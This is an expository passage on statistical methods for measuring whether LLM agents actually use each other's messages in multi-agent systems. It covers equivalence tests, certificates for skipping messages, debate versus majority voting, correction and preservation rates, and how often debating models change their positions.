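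An equivalence test can show that a message's effect is too small to matter. The experimenter chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the effect is at least as large as the margin in the positive direction, and the other tests the same in the negative direction. If the data reject both possibilities at the 5% level, which happens when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, the effect is practically equivalent to zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance, since otherwise an experimenter could choose one just wide enough to fit the interval.

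Suppose the company had decided beforehand that an excess of less than five points would not matter. The 90% interval for another invoice's note runs from −0.3 to 8.3, so the effect might be zero or well above the margin. If the content had no effect, about 480 invoices would give an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within five points. If the true excess were four points, the company would need nearly 700 invoices for an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 8,600 for the same chance of showing that it is below five.

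Cheng and colleagues used equivalence tests on the numerical caches that LatentMAS passes between agents. They compared accuracy after the right cache with accuracy after another question's cache, and set a margin of ±2.8 points before seeing the results, because the developers of LatentMAS had reported an overall gain of 2.8% over agents that exchange text. All seven comparisons with Qwen3 models passed. Together with the invented audit, they illustrate the four possible outcomes, with 90% intervals in brackets:

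| | Effect shown to be within the margin | Effect not shown to be within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference detected** | Qwen3-4B on school mathematics: 1.52 points (1.08 to 1.96) | Invented audit, no note: 7 points (2.4 to 11.6) |
| **No difference detected** | Qwen3-8B on school mathematics: 0.00 points (−0.98 to 0.98) | Invented audit, another invoice's note: 4 points (−0.3 to 8.3) |

Two comparisons with Mistral-Nemo did not pass, although their intervals (−2.55 to 0.31 and −2.74 to 0.98) were inside the margin. Cheng and colleagues had planned to use a stricter standard because they were running several tests, and these two results narrowly missed it.

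The result depends heavily on the margin. Only two of the seven Qwen3 intervals would have fitted within the one-point margin that Zhang and Emu used. These tests also measure only average accuracy, so messages could still have changed individual answers in ways that cancelled out.

### When no answer changes

If the replacement changes no answers at all, the formula for the standard error gives zero, which would wrongly suggest complete certainty. Instead, we can ask how high the true change rate could be without making this result implausible. If each answer changes with probability *p*, the chance of no changes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives

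$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. With no changes in 200 tasks, the true rate is therefore below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. With no changes in 30 tasks, it could still be nearly 10%.

The trials must be different tasks drawn from the kind the experimenter cares about. If the recipient's behavior doesn't change in 200 runs of one task, the resulting bound on how often the message changes behavior applies only to that task.

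### Certifying that a message can be skipped

In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (November 2026), Li and colleagues turned a test of this kind into a rule for running a system. A receiver normally waits for another agent's message before answering. The researchers wanted to find questions where the receiver's answer without the message would almost always match its answer with it.

The message was either a text with background knowledge or a cache translated by Cache-to-Cache. Before deciding whether to ask for it, the system had the receiver read the question alone and recorded the probability of the receiver's most likely answer. If the receiver was confident enough, it answered without the message.

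To choose the level of confidence, the researchers ran the receiver with and without the message on a separate set of questions. Suppose that at some level the system would skip *n* messages, and that *k* of the receiver's answers would change as a result. The level passes if

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\,0.05)\le k\big]\le 0.001$$

If 5% of skipped answers really changed, a level would pass the test at most one time in a thousand. The researchers tried 20 levels, so the chance of accepting an unsafe one was at most 2%. They used the most permissive level that passed, and if none did, the system kept sending every message. The test compares only the receiver's own answers, so nobody needs to know which answers are correct.

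The smallest sample that can pass is 135 answers, all unchanged, because 0.95^135 is just below 0.001 and 0.95^134 is just above it. If one answer changes, the sample has to be at least 181. At the usual 95% confidence, 59 answers would be enough if all were unchanged.

Li and colleagues certified 12 of their 31 main combinations of models, test and message type. The certified systems skipped between 39.6% and 95.0% of messages. In eleven tests on new questions, between 0.7% and 2.9% of skipped answers changed, and the upper end of the 95% interval was always below 5%. Three of the certificates lack the intended guarantee because the researchers had used the same questions to choose their measure of confidence, but those systems also passed when tested on new questions.

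Where text messages improved accuracy, skipping many of them preserved most of the gain:

| Receiver and test | Messages skipped | Skipped answers that changed | Accuracy with no messages | Accuracy with every message | Accuracy with skipping | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenBookQA | 59.1% | 3 of 440 | 80.4% | 83.1% | 82.7% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.7% | 15 of 794 | 81.3% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 95% |
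| Qwen3-8B, OpenBookQA | 80.0% | 12 of 595 | 83.1% | 87.0% | 86.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenBookQA, sender also given a relevant fact | 75.0% | 16 of 558 | 83.1% | 91.1% | 89.7% | 82% |
| Three-agent system, QASC | 39.9% | 5 of 798 | 63.8% | 76.6% | 76.4% | 98% |
| 32B model, OpenBookQA | 68.4% | 2 of 509 | 90.3% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 100% |

All of these tests used science questions. In the last two rows, the researchers fixed every rule in advance and also used some correct answers to limit the loss of accuracy. In the three-agent system, the messages came from an agent that checked the answer.

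In the fourth row, messages that included the extra fact raised accuracy by 8 points overall, yet the system could skip three-quarters of them because they made almost no difference on those questions. The receiver may have read the skippable messages and agreed with them, so the certificate is evidence that they were redundant, not that the receiver ignored them.

A certificate also does not show that messages are useful on the remaining questions. Every certified system that used caches was less accurate with them than without. On OpenBookQA, for instance, caches lowered Qwen3-8B's correct answers from 617 to 598 out of 742. The certificate covers the skipped questions as a group, not each subject separately. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering 14 disciplines, skipping caches changed 12 of 72 answers in engineering, although it changed fewer than 5% of answers overall.

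The other 19 combinations could not be certified. They included all six that paired the smallest receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, with a Qwen sender. On the two science tests, the messages changed about half of this receiver's answers, and its confidence poorly predicted which ones. All seven combinations that paired an OLMo receiver or a small Llama sender with a model from another family also failed. The OLMo combinations failed partly because the scoring program could not read 4% to 17% of OLMo's answers.

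However, failing the test is not evidence that the messages mattered. For one medium-sized receiver, only 12 of 256 skipped answers (4.7%) changed. At that rate, showing that the true rate was below 5% would have required 79,333 calibration questions.

A separate trial on school mathematics also failed. The researchers measured the receiver's confidence in the final number after it had worked out the solution, when it was almost always certain. Uncertainty was exactly zero on 378 of the 400 questions used to set the levels, although the message changed 19.3% of answers on a later set of questions.

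Li and colleagues avoided a noise floor by having the models always choose the most probable word fragment, and identical reruns reproduced every answer. In the invented audit, the receiver changed 11% of its answers even when the message stayed the same. A receiver that noisy could be certified only if its confident answers were much more stable than the rest.

### Gains from messages without relevant content

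Li and colleagues also examined an argument that designers use for keeping several communication paths. It concerns a receiver that can answer alone, with a text message, or with a cache. For each question, a hypothetical selector that knows the correct answer picks a path that gets it right, if there is one. Across seven combinations of models and test, this selector scored between 2.0 and 17.8 points higher than the best single path. One could infer from this gain that the messages contain information the receiver lacks.

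To test this, the researchers replaced the messages with two inputs that contained nothing about the answer. One was the question with its answer options shifted by one position, and the other was the question with a message about a different question. They adjusted the comparison so that these controls changed as many answers as the real messages did. The controls reproduced a median of 76% of the selector's gain over the receiver alone (95% interval 68% to 89%).

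This happens because the selector's accuracy rises with every answer that changes from wrong to right and doesn't fall when one changes from right to wrong. With Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA, moving the options corrected 48 answers and made 66 right answers wrong. The receiver became less accurate overall, but the selector could still use all 48 corrections. Text messages corrected 46 answers and made only 18 right answers wrong.

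The real messages and the controls changed different answers, so it would be wrong to conclude that 76% of the messages' benefit had nothing to do with their content. In six of the seven combinations, the receiver answered more questions correctly with the right text message than with one about another question. But the experiment casts doubt on using the selector's gain as evidence that the messages' content was useful.

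### Implementation checks and common errors

Before trusting a result, the experimenter should run the replacement procedure using the original message as its own replacement. The receiver should then change its answers no more often than in an ordinary rerun. If it changes them more often, the procedure is altering something besides the message. Li and colleagues ran this kind of check on their tool for moving answer options. When set to leave the options in place, the tool reproduced the earlier output exactly on 16 questions from each test.

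Zhang and Emu require two related checks. First, when the experimenter blocks the receiver from reading the message, swapping one message for another must have no effect beyond the noise floor. If it does, the message is reaching the receiver by another route. Second, when the experimenter replaces the message about another problem with the correct message, the measured content effect must be zero.

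A broken procedure can also hide an effect, for example if the software keeps using a stored copy of the old prompt. Sending random tokens would expose this fault, and so would a few tasks that are impossible without the message. If the test finds no effect in these checks, finding none elsewhere is weak evidence that the recipient ignored the message.

The program that reads the answers can cause errors too. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, the software recorded an unreadable choice as option B and logged an error. Under such a rule, a replacement that only made replies harder to read would seem to push the receiver towards B. For one of Li and colleagues' systems, 11 of 1,047 skipped answers (1.1%) changed according to their own program, compared with 54 of 1,044 (5.2%) according to the standard program for Cache-to-Cache. The standard program had rejected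 valid answers because they contained strings such as "tan" and "sin", which it treated as mathematics.

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Counting chance variation as an effect | Identical reruns change almost as many answers as the replacement |
| Changing something besides the message | Replacing a message with itself changes more answers than a rerun |
| Failing to deliver the replacement | Even random tokens have no effect |
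| Leaving a copy of the message elsewhere in the input | The receiver mentions details that appeared only in the deleted message |
| Misreading the receiver's answers | The share of unreadable answers differs between conditions |
| Using a model that the provider updates during the test | Reruns from the first and last days differ more often than reruns from the same day |
| Counting repeated runs of one task as separate tasks | The interval widens when the experimenter resamples whole tasks |
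| Treating a non-significant result as no effect | The interval extends beyond the margin |
| Choosing the margin after seeing the results | There is no earlier record of it, and it only just contains the interval |
| Tuning the test on the same tasks that it then evaluates | The result weakens on new tasks |
| Picking the best answer from several conditions afterwards | Messages without relevant content produce a similar gain |

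## Why average accuracy does not show whether messages were used

A cheaper alternative to peer debate is to have several models answer a question independently and take the most common answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods on seven tests, ranging from arithmetic to commonsense questions, with five copies of one model as the agents. Each debate also ended in a vote. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

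| Model | One agent | Vote, no debate | Two rounds of debate | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

Debate did better than a plain vote on some individual tests. On commonsense questions, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.7% after two rounds of debate and 83.0% with the vote. The comparison also depends on how a program extracts the agents' answers. On school mathematics, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with a program from an earlier study. When the researchers had the agents state their answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

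Debate could add this little even if the agents used each other's messages. Suppose that every agent reads all five answers and switches to the most common one. If three agents start out right, the other two become right, but if three agree on a wrong answer, two that started out right become wrong. The vote after the debate then matches the vote before it on every question, even though the messages determined every agent's final answer.

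### A model in which agents listen and accuracy stays flat

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which agents take account of every answer they see. Agent *i* has a positive number *α* for each possible answer, which works like a count of the evidence for it. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total, and this is also the probability that the agent gives it. After each round, the agent counts how many of the agents it can see, including itself, gave each answer, and adds these counts *c* to its evidence. If answer 1 is the right one, then

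$$\alpha_{i,t}=\alpha_{i,t-1}+c_{i,t},\qquad p_{i,t}=\frac{\alpha^{(1)}_{i,t}}{\sum_k \alpha^{(k)}_{i,t}}$$

where *p* is the agent's belief in the right answer after round *t*.

Suppose that five identical agents each start with 3 units of evidence for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that each believes the right answer with 60% confidence. All of them see all five answers. If *c* of those are right, every agent's new belief is (3 + *c*)/10:

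| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |

The new beliefs average exactly 60%, the same as before. Yet the actual belief moves by at least 10 points about 65% of the time. Replacing one wrong answer with a right one always raises it by 10 points, so an experimenter who changed the answer in a message would find an effect every time. Agents with less initial evidence would react even more. If they started with 0.6 and 0.4 units, a single round could take their belief to anywhere between 10% and 93%, and the average would still be 60%.

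A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief is a martingale whenever it equals the average belief of the agents it can see. The agent then adds a batch of answers in which the expected share of correct answers matches the share it already has. The condition holds for identical agents that all see one another. It can fail, for example, when three agents form a line and see only their neighbours, because their beliefs may differ after one round. An agent's expected belief then moves up or down towards the average belief of the agents it can see.

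The example also suggests why a vote after a debate can be slightly less accurate than one before it. The five agents' first vote is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, their vote is right 66.7% of the time, even though each agent is still right 60% of the time on average. The agents have all updated on the same five answers, so they now tend to be wrong together, and a vote corrects fewer of their errors.

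Choi and colleagues tested the model by tracking the five agents' average accuracy, without a vote, over five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, this average changed by about a point or less on four of the seven tests and fell on the other three, by 4.6 points on arithmetic, 4.5 on school mathematics and 8.9 on formal logic. The first value for arithmetic is 54.0%, whereas a single agent averaged 81.4%, so the measurements seem to begin after the agents first exchanged answers. If so, they leave out a large drop that the model does not predict, though the longer prompts may have caused some of it.

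In a more direct test on formal logic, the researchers ran the next round five times from the same starting point. In six comparisons, the reruns' mean accuracy differed from the accuracy before the round by only 0.5 to 2.3 points. This supports the claim that average accuracy stays roughly flat, at least on that test, but it does not show how many individual answers changed.

### Correction and preservation rates

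Li and colleagues counted those changes in *Beyond Final Accuracy* (October 2026). In the experiment with medical exam questions described earlier, and in others like it, they froze the first answers and reasoning of three copies of Qwen3-4B. They used every ordered pair of agents as sender and receiver, and the receiver revised its answer with or without the sender's message. Every condition starts from the same frozen answers, so differences between conditions can't come from different first answers.

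The correction rate is how often a wrong receiver becomes right after getting a message from a right sender, and the preservation rate is how often a right receiver stays right after getting one from a wrong sender. On medical exam questions (MedQA), seeing the sender's full reasoning instead of no message raised the same receivers' correction rate from 6.90% to 80.17% and lowered their preservation rate from 98.28% to 42.24%. Yet the estimated accuracy over all questions rose only from 70.28% to 70.89%.

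Counting the cases reconciles these figures. There were 300 questions with six ordered pairs each, or 1,800 revisions. On 180 questions all three agents started out right, so those 1,080 revisions had nothing to correct. The other 720 divide up as follows:

| At the start | Revisions | Right afterwards, no message | Right afterwards, full reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver wrong, sender right | 116 | 8 | 93 | +85 |
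| Receiver right, sender wrong | 116 | 114 | 49 | −65 |
| Both wrong | 436 | 11 | 2 | −9 |
| Both right | 52 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Total | 720 | 185 | 196 | +11 |

With the 1,080 revisions added, estimated accuracy is (185 + 1,080)/1,800 = 70.28% without a message and (196 + 1,080)/1,800 = 70.89% with one. The researchers ran only 34 of the 1,080 in each condition. The receiver stayed right in all 34, and the estimates assume it would have done so in the rest.

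In 86 cases the receiver was right only with the message, and in 75 it was right only without it. Correctness therefore differed between the two conditions in 161 of the 720 cases (22%), although the net gain was only 11. Accuracy also does not reflect most of the 60 cases in which both agents were wrong and the receiver adopted the sender's different wrong answer.

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain changes on this scale. Without a message, receivers changed their first answer in 27 of the 720 cases, so two runs without messages should differ in no more than about 7.5% of cases. With the full message, receivers changed their first answer in 224 cases (31%).

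Average accuracy can be the same whether a receiver ignores every message or always copies the sender. A receiver that never changes its answer would have a correction rate of 0% and a preservation rate of 100%. For a receiver that always copies the sender, the rates would be reversed. Li and colleagues test each pair of agents in both directions, so every disagreement between a right and a wrong agent supplies one case where the receiver starts out wrong and one where it starts out right. Both receivers would therefore be right in exactly half of these cases.

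The pattern was similar on the other three main tests (all figures in percent, without a message and then with full reasoning):

| Test | Correction | Preservation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 8.2, then 80.6 | 92.9, then 34.7 | 93.93, then 94.13 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.0, then 51.1 | 92.4, then 52.2 | 94.74, then 94.68 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 14.0, then 74.6 | 96.5, then 47.4 | 54.58, then 56.32 |

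Agents rarely found an answer that neither the sender nor the receiver had at the start. When both were wrong, 0.3% to 1.4% of receivers became right after reading the sender's reasoning. Opinion questions have no right answer, so researchers have to measure changes of position instead of accuracy.

### Bare answers and a stricter prompt

Changing the message or the receiver's instructions can also have a large effect on listening and hardly any on accuracy. The last column of this table counts right answers among the 232 MedQA cases in which one agent started out right and the other wrong:

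| What the receiver gets | Correction | Preservation | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.90% | 98.28% | 122 |
| The sender's answer only | 38.79% | 80.17% | 138 |
| Full reasoning | 80.17% | 42.24% | 142 |
| Full reasoning, with a stricter prompt | 56.90% | 67.24% | 144 |

When the message included the reasoning as well as the answer, 69% of receivers changed their answers, compared with 29% when it gave only the answer. However, adding the reasoning produced only four more right answers in 232 cases, a gain of 1.7 percentage points (95% interval −4.3 to 7.8). There is no clear evidence that the reasoning helped receivers decide when to change.

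Sending only the bare answer may be no more selective than withholding some messages at random. Li and colleagues calculated what would happen if a receiver got the full reasoning in randomly chosen cases and nothing in the others. On MedQA, sending the full reasoning about 32% of the time would match the bare answer's preservation rate and give a correction rate of about 31%. The bare answer's correction rate is higher, at 38.79%, but the interval for the difference includes zero, as it does on the other three tests.

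The ordinary prompt already told the receiver to change its answer only if it found a concrete error or better-supported evidence. The stricter prompt told it to test each claim in the message against the problem, test its own earlier reasoning in the same way, and answer from the claims that passed. This made receivers harder to persuade, whether the sender was right or wrong. Accuracy rose by only two cases in 232, so a designer who checked nothing else might conclude that the new prompt had done nothing.

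The choice matters more when one agent is better than the other. If the rates in the table stayed the same but the sender was right in 80% of disagreements, receivers would end up right in about 73% of disagreements with the full reasoning and 59% with the stricter prompt. If the sender was right in only 20%, those figures would be 50% and 65%, and sending no message would be best, since receivers would then be right in 80%. These differences are very small in the experiment because the agents are copies of one model, so each is equally likely to be right when they disagree.

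### Ways around the martingale result

The martingale theorem covers only agents that update in a particular way, so it doesn't rule out debate beating a vote. Several research groups have changed one of its assumptions.

In the original model, every answer counts equally. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each answer by the confidence the agent states, from 0 to 10. It proves that the expected belief in the right answer rises if more confident answers are more often right. In the example with five agents, if right answers counted 1.2 times and wrong ones 0.8 times, the expected belief would rise from 60% to 64% in one round. Models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so the paper trains its debaters to report confidence accurately and to use other agents' confidence. Over eight question sets, the trained debaters beat a vote by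 an average of 1.6 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 points with Llama 3.1 8B.

However, the vote appears to come from the untrained models, so the training may have improved the agents in other ways. A closer comparison is with debaters that were trained to combine answers but not rewarded for accurate confidence. When both groups started from diverse answers, the confidence reward added 2.0 and 1.3 points.

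Zhu and colleagues' other proposal is to start the debate from diverse answers. This drops the assumption that the debate starts from ordinary independent answers, but doesn't change the update rule, and therefore doesn't change the martingale. The method draws ten answers and picks five that include as many different ones as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91%.

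Picking for variety can also lower the share of correct answers the agents start with. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the method picks all three wrong answers and only two right ones. Agents that only counted answers could not make up for this on average. The gains over voting averaged 1.2 points with Qwen and 0.9 with Llama, but accuracy on the full MMLU test, which covers 57 subjects, fell by 2.1 and 2.4 points. A vote among all ten answers would have been a fairer comparison than a vote among five.

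Another change is to let only one agent update, and only when it is unsure. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), a leader answers first, then consults other agents one at a time if the probabilities behind its answer indicate uncertainty. This breaks the symmetry condition, since the leader's belief need not equal the average belief of the agents it hears from. The theorem therefore no longer applies, but this does not guarantee that accuracy will rise. Yoa and colleagues' proof of improvement also assumes that the consulted agents are right often enough, that a right one helps the leader, and that wrong ones do no harm on average. Li and colleagues' preservation rates give reason to doubt the last assumption.

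On three mathematics tests with two commercial models, the method scored between 0 and 2.2 points higher than a vote among seven answers. The reduction in computation was larger. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% with the method, using about 1,100 tokens per question. The vote scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and ordinary debate scored 74.8% with 11,800.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, drop the assumption that an agent gets its evidence only from counting answers. They add a term *β* for what the agent works out when it examines the other solutions:

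$$\alpha_{i,t}-\alpha_{i,t-1}=w_i\,c_{i,t}+\beta_{i,t-1}$$

Here *w* is the weight on the counts. The expected belief rises if *β* favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's current belief does. In the same example, suppose this examination adds one unit of evidence, 0.9 of it on the right answer. The expected belief then rises from 60% to (3 + 0.9 + 3)/11, or about 63%.

To strengthen this ability, Liu and colleagues had a model write several solutions to a mathematics problem, then read two that reached different answers, and rewarded it for reaching the right answer. They compared it with a model that had similar training on problems but none in debate. Averaged over four mathematics tests, the gain from one round of debate over a vote was 0.1 points without debate training and 3.5 with it for Qwen3-4B-Base, and −0.6 and 4.9 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Each gain compares debate with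 voting by the same trained model, so better problem-solving alone doesn't explain it. On MATH500, however, debate still lowered the 4B model's accuracy by 1.1 points after debate training.

Further rounds may not help much. In this model, evidence accumulates, so each round shifts the belief less than the one before. The agents' answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. In Liu and colleagues' bound on the vote's error, five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent agents.

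The remaining assumption is that an answer gains support only because agents repeat it, whether or not it is true. If a receiver can check answers, it may prefer a right one that only a minority gave. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, write the gain of debate over a vote as

$$G = H R + N I - V L$$

*H* is the share of questions on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer, and *R* is how often debate reaches the right answer on those questions. *N* is the share on which no agent has the right answer, and *I* is how often debate reaches it on those. *V* is the share on which the vote is right, and *L* is how often debate makes it wrong. Agents that all start out wrong rarely recover, so most of any gain has to come from the product *H R*.

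With similar computing budgets, ordinary debate among four Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% accuracy over eight question sets, and a vote among 20 answers averaged 71.6%. About 2.5 points of that 3.2-point difference came from a single set of 60 questions on morality. To measure what the exchange added, Zhao and colleagues applied the same final procedure, a vote followed by a judgement, before the debate and after each round. Accuracy was 76.5% before the debate, 78.3% after two rounds and 78.5% after three, so the exchange added about two points. On one mathematics test, all four groups of agents running on OLMo-3-7B ended with lower accuracy than their initial vote, although in each group the vote missed a right answer that some agent had on 3% to 6% of the questions.

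They also intervened on the messages directly. They chose questions that some agents had first answered correctly and others incorrectly, and kept the question, the candidate answers and the receiver's first answer fixed. Adding three short messages that supported the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%, averaged over two models and two tests. The gain ranged from 4 points for Qwen3-4B to 58 for OLMo-3-7B, both on the same test. These receivers clearly used the messages, but because every message supported the right answer, a receiver that adopted whatever answer the messages supported would also have improved.

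In another test, Zhao and colleagues removed every stated answer from the arguments and compared right reasoning with wrong reasoning of the same length. The receiver favoured the right answer more after right reasoning in all four combinations of model and test, so the content of the argument mattered, not just the repetition of an answer. A receiver that accepted any argument would produce the same result, since wrong reasoning would move it towards a wrong answer. To find out whether a receiver can tell good arguments from bad ones, an experimenter would have to give equally strong support to a wrong answer and check whether it moves the receiver less.

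## How often debating models change their positions

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) examined how often debaters change their positions on matters of opinion. It used 50 questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Language models debated these questions in committees of two or three. Some committees contained only copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some mixed three models of the GPT-5.6 family, and some combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from other developers.

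Each member first chose one of the survey's options and wrote a paragraph defending it. The members then replied to one another, for four turns in pairs and five in groups of three. At every turn, a member wrote a reply, labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and restated its own option and reasons. The other members saw only the reply. Qian had decided in advance whether each turn would carry a friendly instruction (look for common ground), a hostile one (stress-test every position) or no instruction about tone.

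Members reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies, depending on the committee, and in 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. Yet members chose the same option in their last turn as at the start of the debate in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

### Five readings of the same debates

Qian read the debates in five ways, one of which has two parts. They support different kinds of conclusion:

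| Reading | Comparison | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported agreement | Labels under friendly and hostile instructions | Strong agreement 61 to 82 points lower when hostile | Intervention on the writer's instructions |
| Agreement in the text | Members' labels and an outside model's ratings of the replies | Same level in 81.8% to 92.2% of replies | Check on the labels |
| Change at each turn | A member's option before and after a turn | Changed in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns | Correlation |
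| Probability of the option | The same option before two consecutive turns | Rose by 3.4 points (Qwen) and 0.6 (Inkling) | Correlation |
| Endorsement of earlier reasons | Rating after a peer's argument and after filler | Fell by about one step in seven for Qwen after disagreement | Intervention on the message |
| Start and finish | First and last options | Unchanged in 92.2% to 96.6% | Before and after, with no control |

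The tone experiment changes the instructions given to the member writing a reply, so it shows that members' labels follow their instructions. It doesn't test whether the message they were answering had any effect. Even hostile members rarely rejected a message outright, and only 9 of 7,797 replies carried the label for strong disagreement. In pairs, hostile copies of Terra mostly reported qualified agreement, while mixed pairs reported qualified disagreement in 43.7% of hostile replies. With no instruction about tone, members strongly agreed with 64.7% to 92.4% of the messages they answered, so many debates had little disagreement that could lead a member to change its position.

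When a peer had disagreed with a member and the member then reported strong agreement with that peer, the member switched options in all 35 turns across the two all-GPT settings and in 11 of 20 turns in mixed pairs. These 55 turns are under 3% of the 2,001 that Qian sampled, but they include roughly half of all the switches.

This pattern is weak evidence that persuasion caused the changes, because the label and the new option came from the same piece of output, and the prompt required the option to be consistent with the reply. A member that strongly endorses a message opposing its own answer is therefore nearly committed to changing that answer. Qian also did not rerun turns on identical input, so some of the switches may be due to chance.

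The probability readings come from Qwen and Inkling, the two models whose output probabilities were available. They gave the option they already held a probability of over 90% on average, and this changed little when a peer disagreed, rising 3.0 points for Qwen and falling 1.3 points for Inkling. Each reading follows a longer conversation than the one before, so a change between readings can't be attributed to any single argument.

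### A peer's argument against filler

For the endorsement test, Qian gave a member two inputs that differed only in the incoming message. One contained the peer's real argument, and the other a sentence about a moderator noting the time, repeated to about the same length as the argument. The member then rated its own earlier paragraph from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

Qwen's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases after a peer had disagreed, but in only 1 of 87 after a peer had strongly agreed. Inkling's rating stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52 cases after a peer had disagreed. The oddness of the filler, a sentence repeated many times, probably doesn't explain Qwen's result, because supportive arguments and filler led to almost the same average rating (6.86 and 6.84).

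Some of these arguments affected how Qwen rated its reasons, even though it nearly always kept its option. In the debate about university education, Terra and Inkling both rejected the statement from the start. Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons: that university is equally important for everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and rewrote its paragraph but kept its option. Anyone counting only changed options would record that exchange as having no effect.

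Qian also made members disagree. In 300 cases from the mixed pairs, one member got a private instruction to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The other member, the recipient, got no new instruction:

| | Ordinary debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient reports strong agreement | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Recipient reports qualified disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
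| Recipient changes its option | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Qwen's rating of its earlier reasons, after filler and then after the argument | 6.76, 6.26 | 6.76, 5.54 |

This is the study's best evidence on whether recipients listen, because the experimenter created the difference between the messages. The recipients' wording changed a great deal, but the options they chose hardly did. The gap of 1.3 points is imprecise, though. Its 95% interval would run from about −3 to 5 points even if all the cases were independent, and they aren't, because they come from the same 50 questions. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the gap.

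### Changes that need no peers

A model may also change its answer just because someone asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this separately. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and the researchers kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. That gave 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, always starting from the same first answer:

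| What the agent gets before answering again | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| A request to reconsider, with nothing from peers | 36.98% |
| The peers' answers | 46.85% |
| The peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% |

Most of the changes in this kind of debate would therefore have happened without the debate. The peers' answers added 9.9 points and their reasoning another 3.7.

Hao and colleagues also calculate a stricter figure, which they call strict conformity. Of the 3,277 agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. This figure probably overestimates peer influence, because each agent reconsidered alone only once, and one that kept its answer might have changed it in a second run. In 1,094 cases the agent changed its answer after seeing the peers' answers but not alone, and in 581 it changed alone but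 not after seeing the peers' answers. If peers had no influence, these two counts should be about equal. The difference between them is the 9.9 points, which may itself be too low, since peers who agree with an agent can stop it from changing.

Of the 960 adoptions, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and the rest, about a third, replaced one wrong answer with another. The balance of corrected and introduced errors fits the correction and preservation rates found in other debates.

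In a smaller experiment, the same researchers set the peers' answers themselves. They showed four peer answers, without reasoning, to each of 250 agents that had started with a wrong answer and kept it when asked alone. When none of the four answers was right, 5.6% of the agents ended up right. This rose to 14.0% with one right answer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The peers' answers certainly influenced these agents, though mostly through the number of peers who gave the same answer.

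### Results that suggest rapid movement

*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) reports that models which read each other's complete solutions converge within one round, which seems to be the opposite of Qian's conclusion. The study gave teams built from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 optimisation problems, such as packing circles into a square. The "tax" is the loss of variety, which was the reason for combining different models.

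The evidence for immediate convergence is weaker than this sounds. The average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229, but in a set-up where three models worked independently and another model merged their proposals. The merging model saw the proposals' scores, and on five of seven problems it copied the best one at least 80% of the time, which is sensible and not a sign of peer pressure. The distance was 0.312 both for debate and for repeated attempts by a single model, so the measure hardly detects differences between model families.

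The conference abstract of *The Interaction Tax* reports that a first exchange lowered the quality of solutions to open-ended problems in 57% of cases, and attributes this to convergence on a single answer. In the full paper, the figure comes from 17 of 30 runs of a critique loop on two problems. Gemini reviewed its own work in these runs, so there were no different models to converge.

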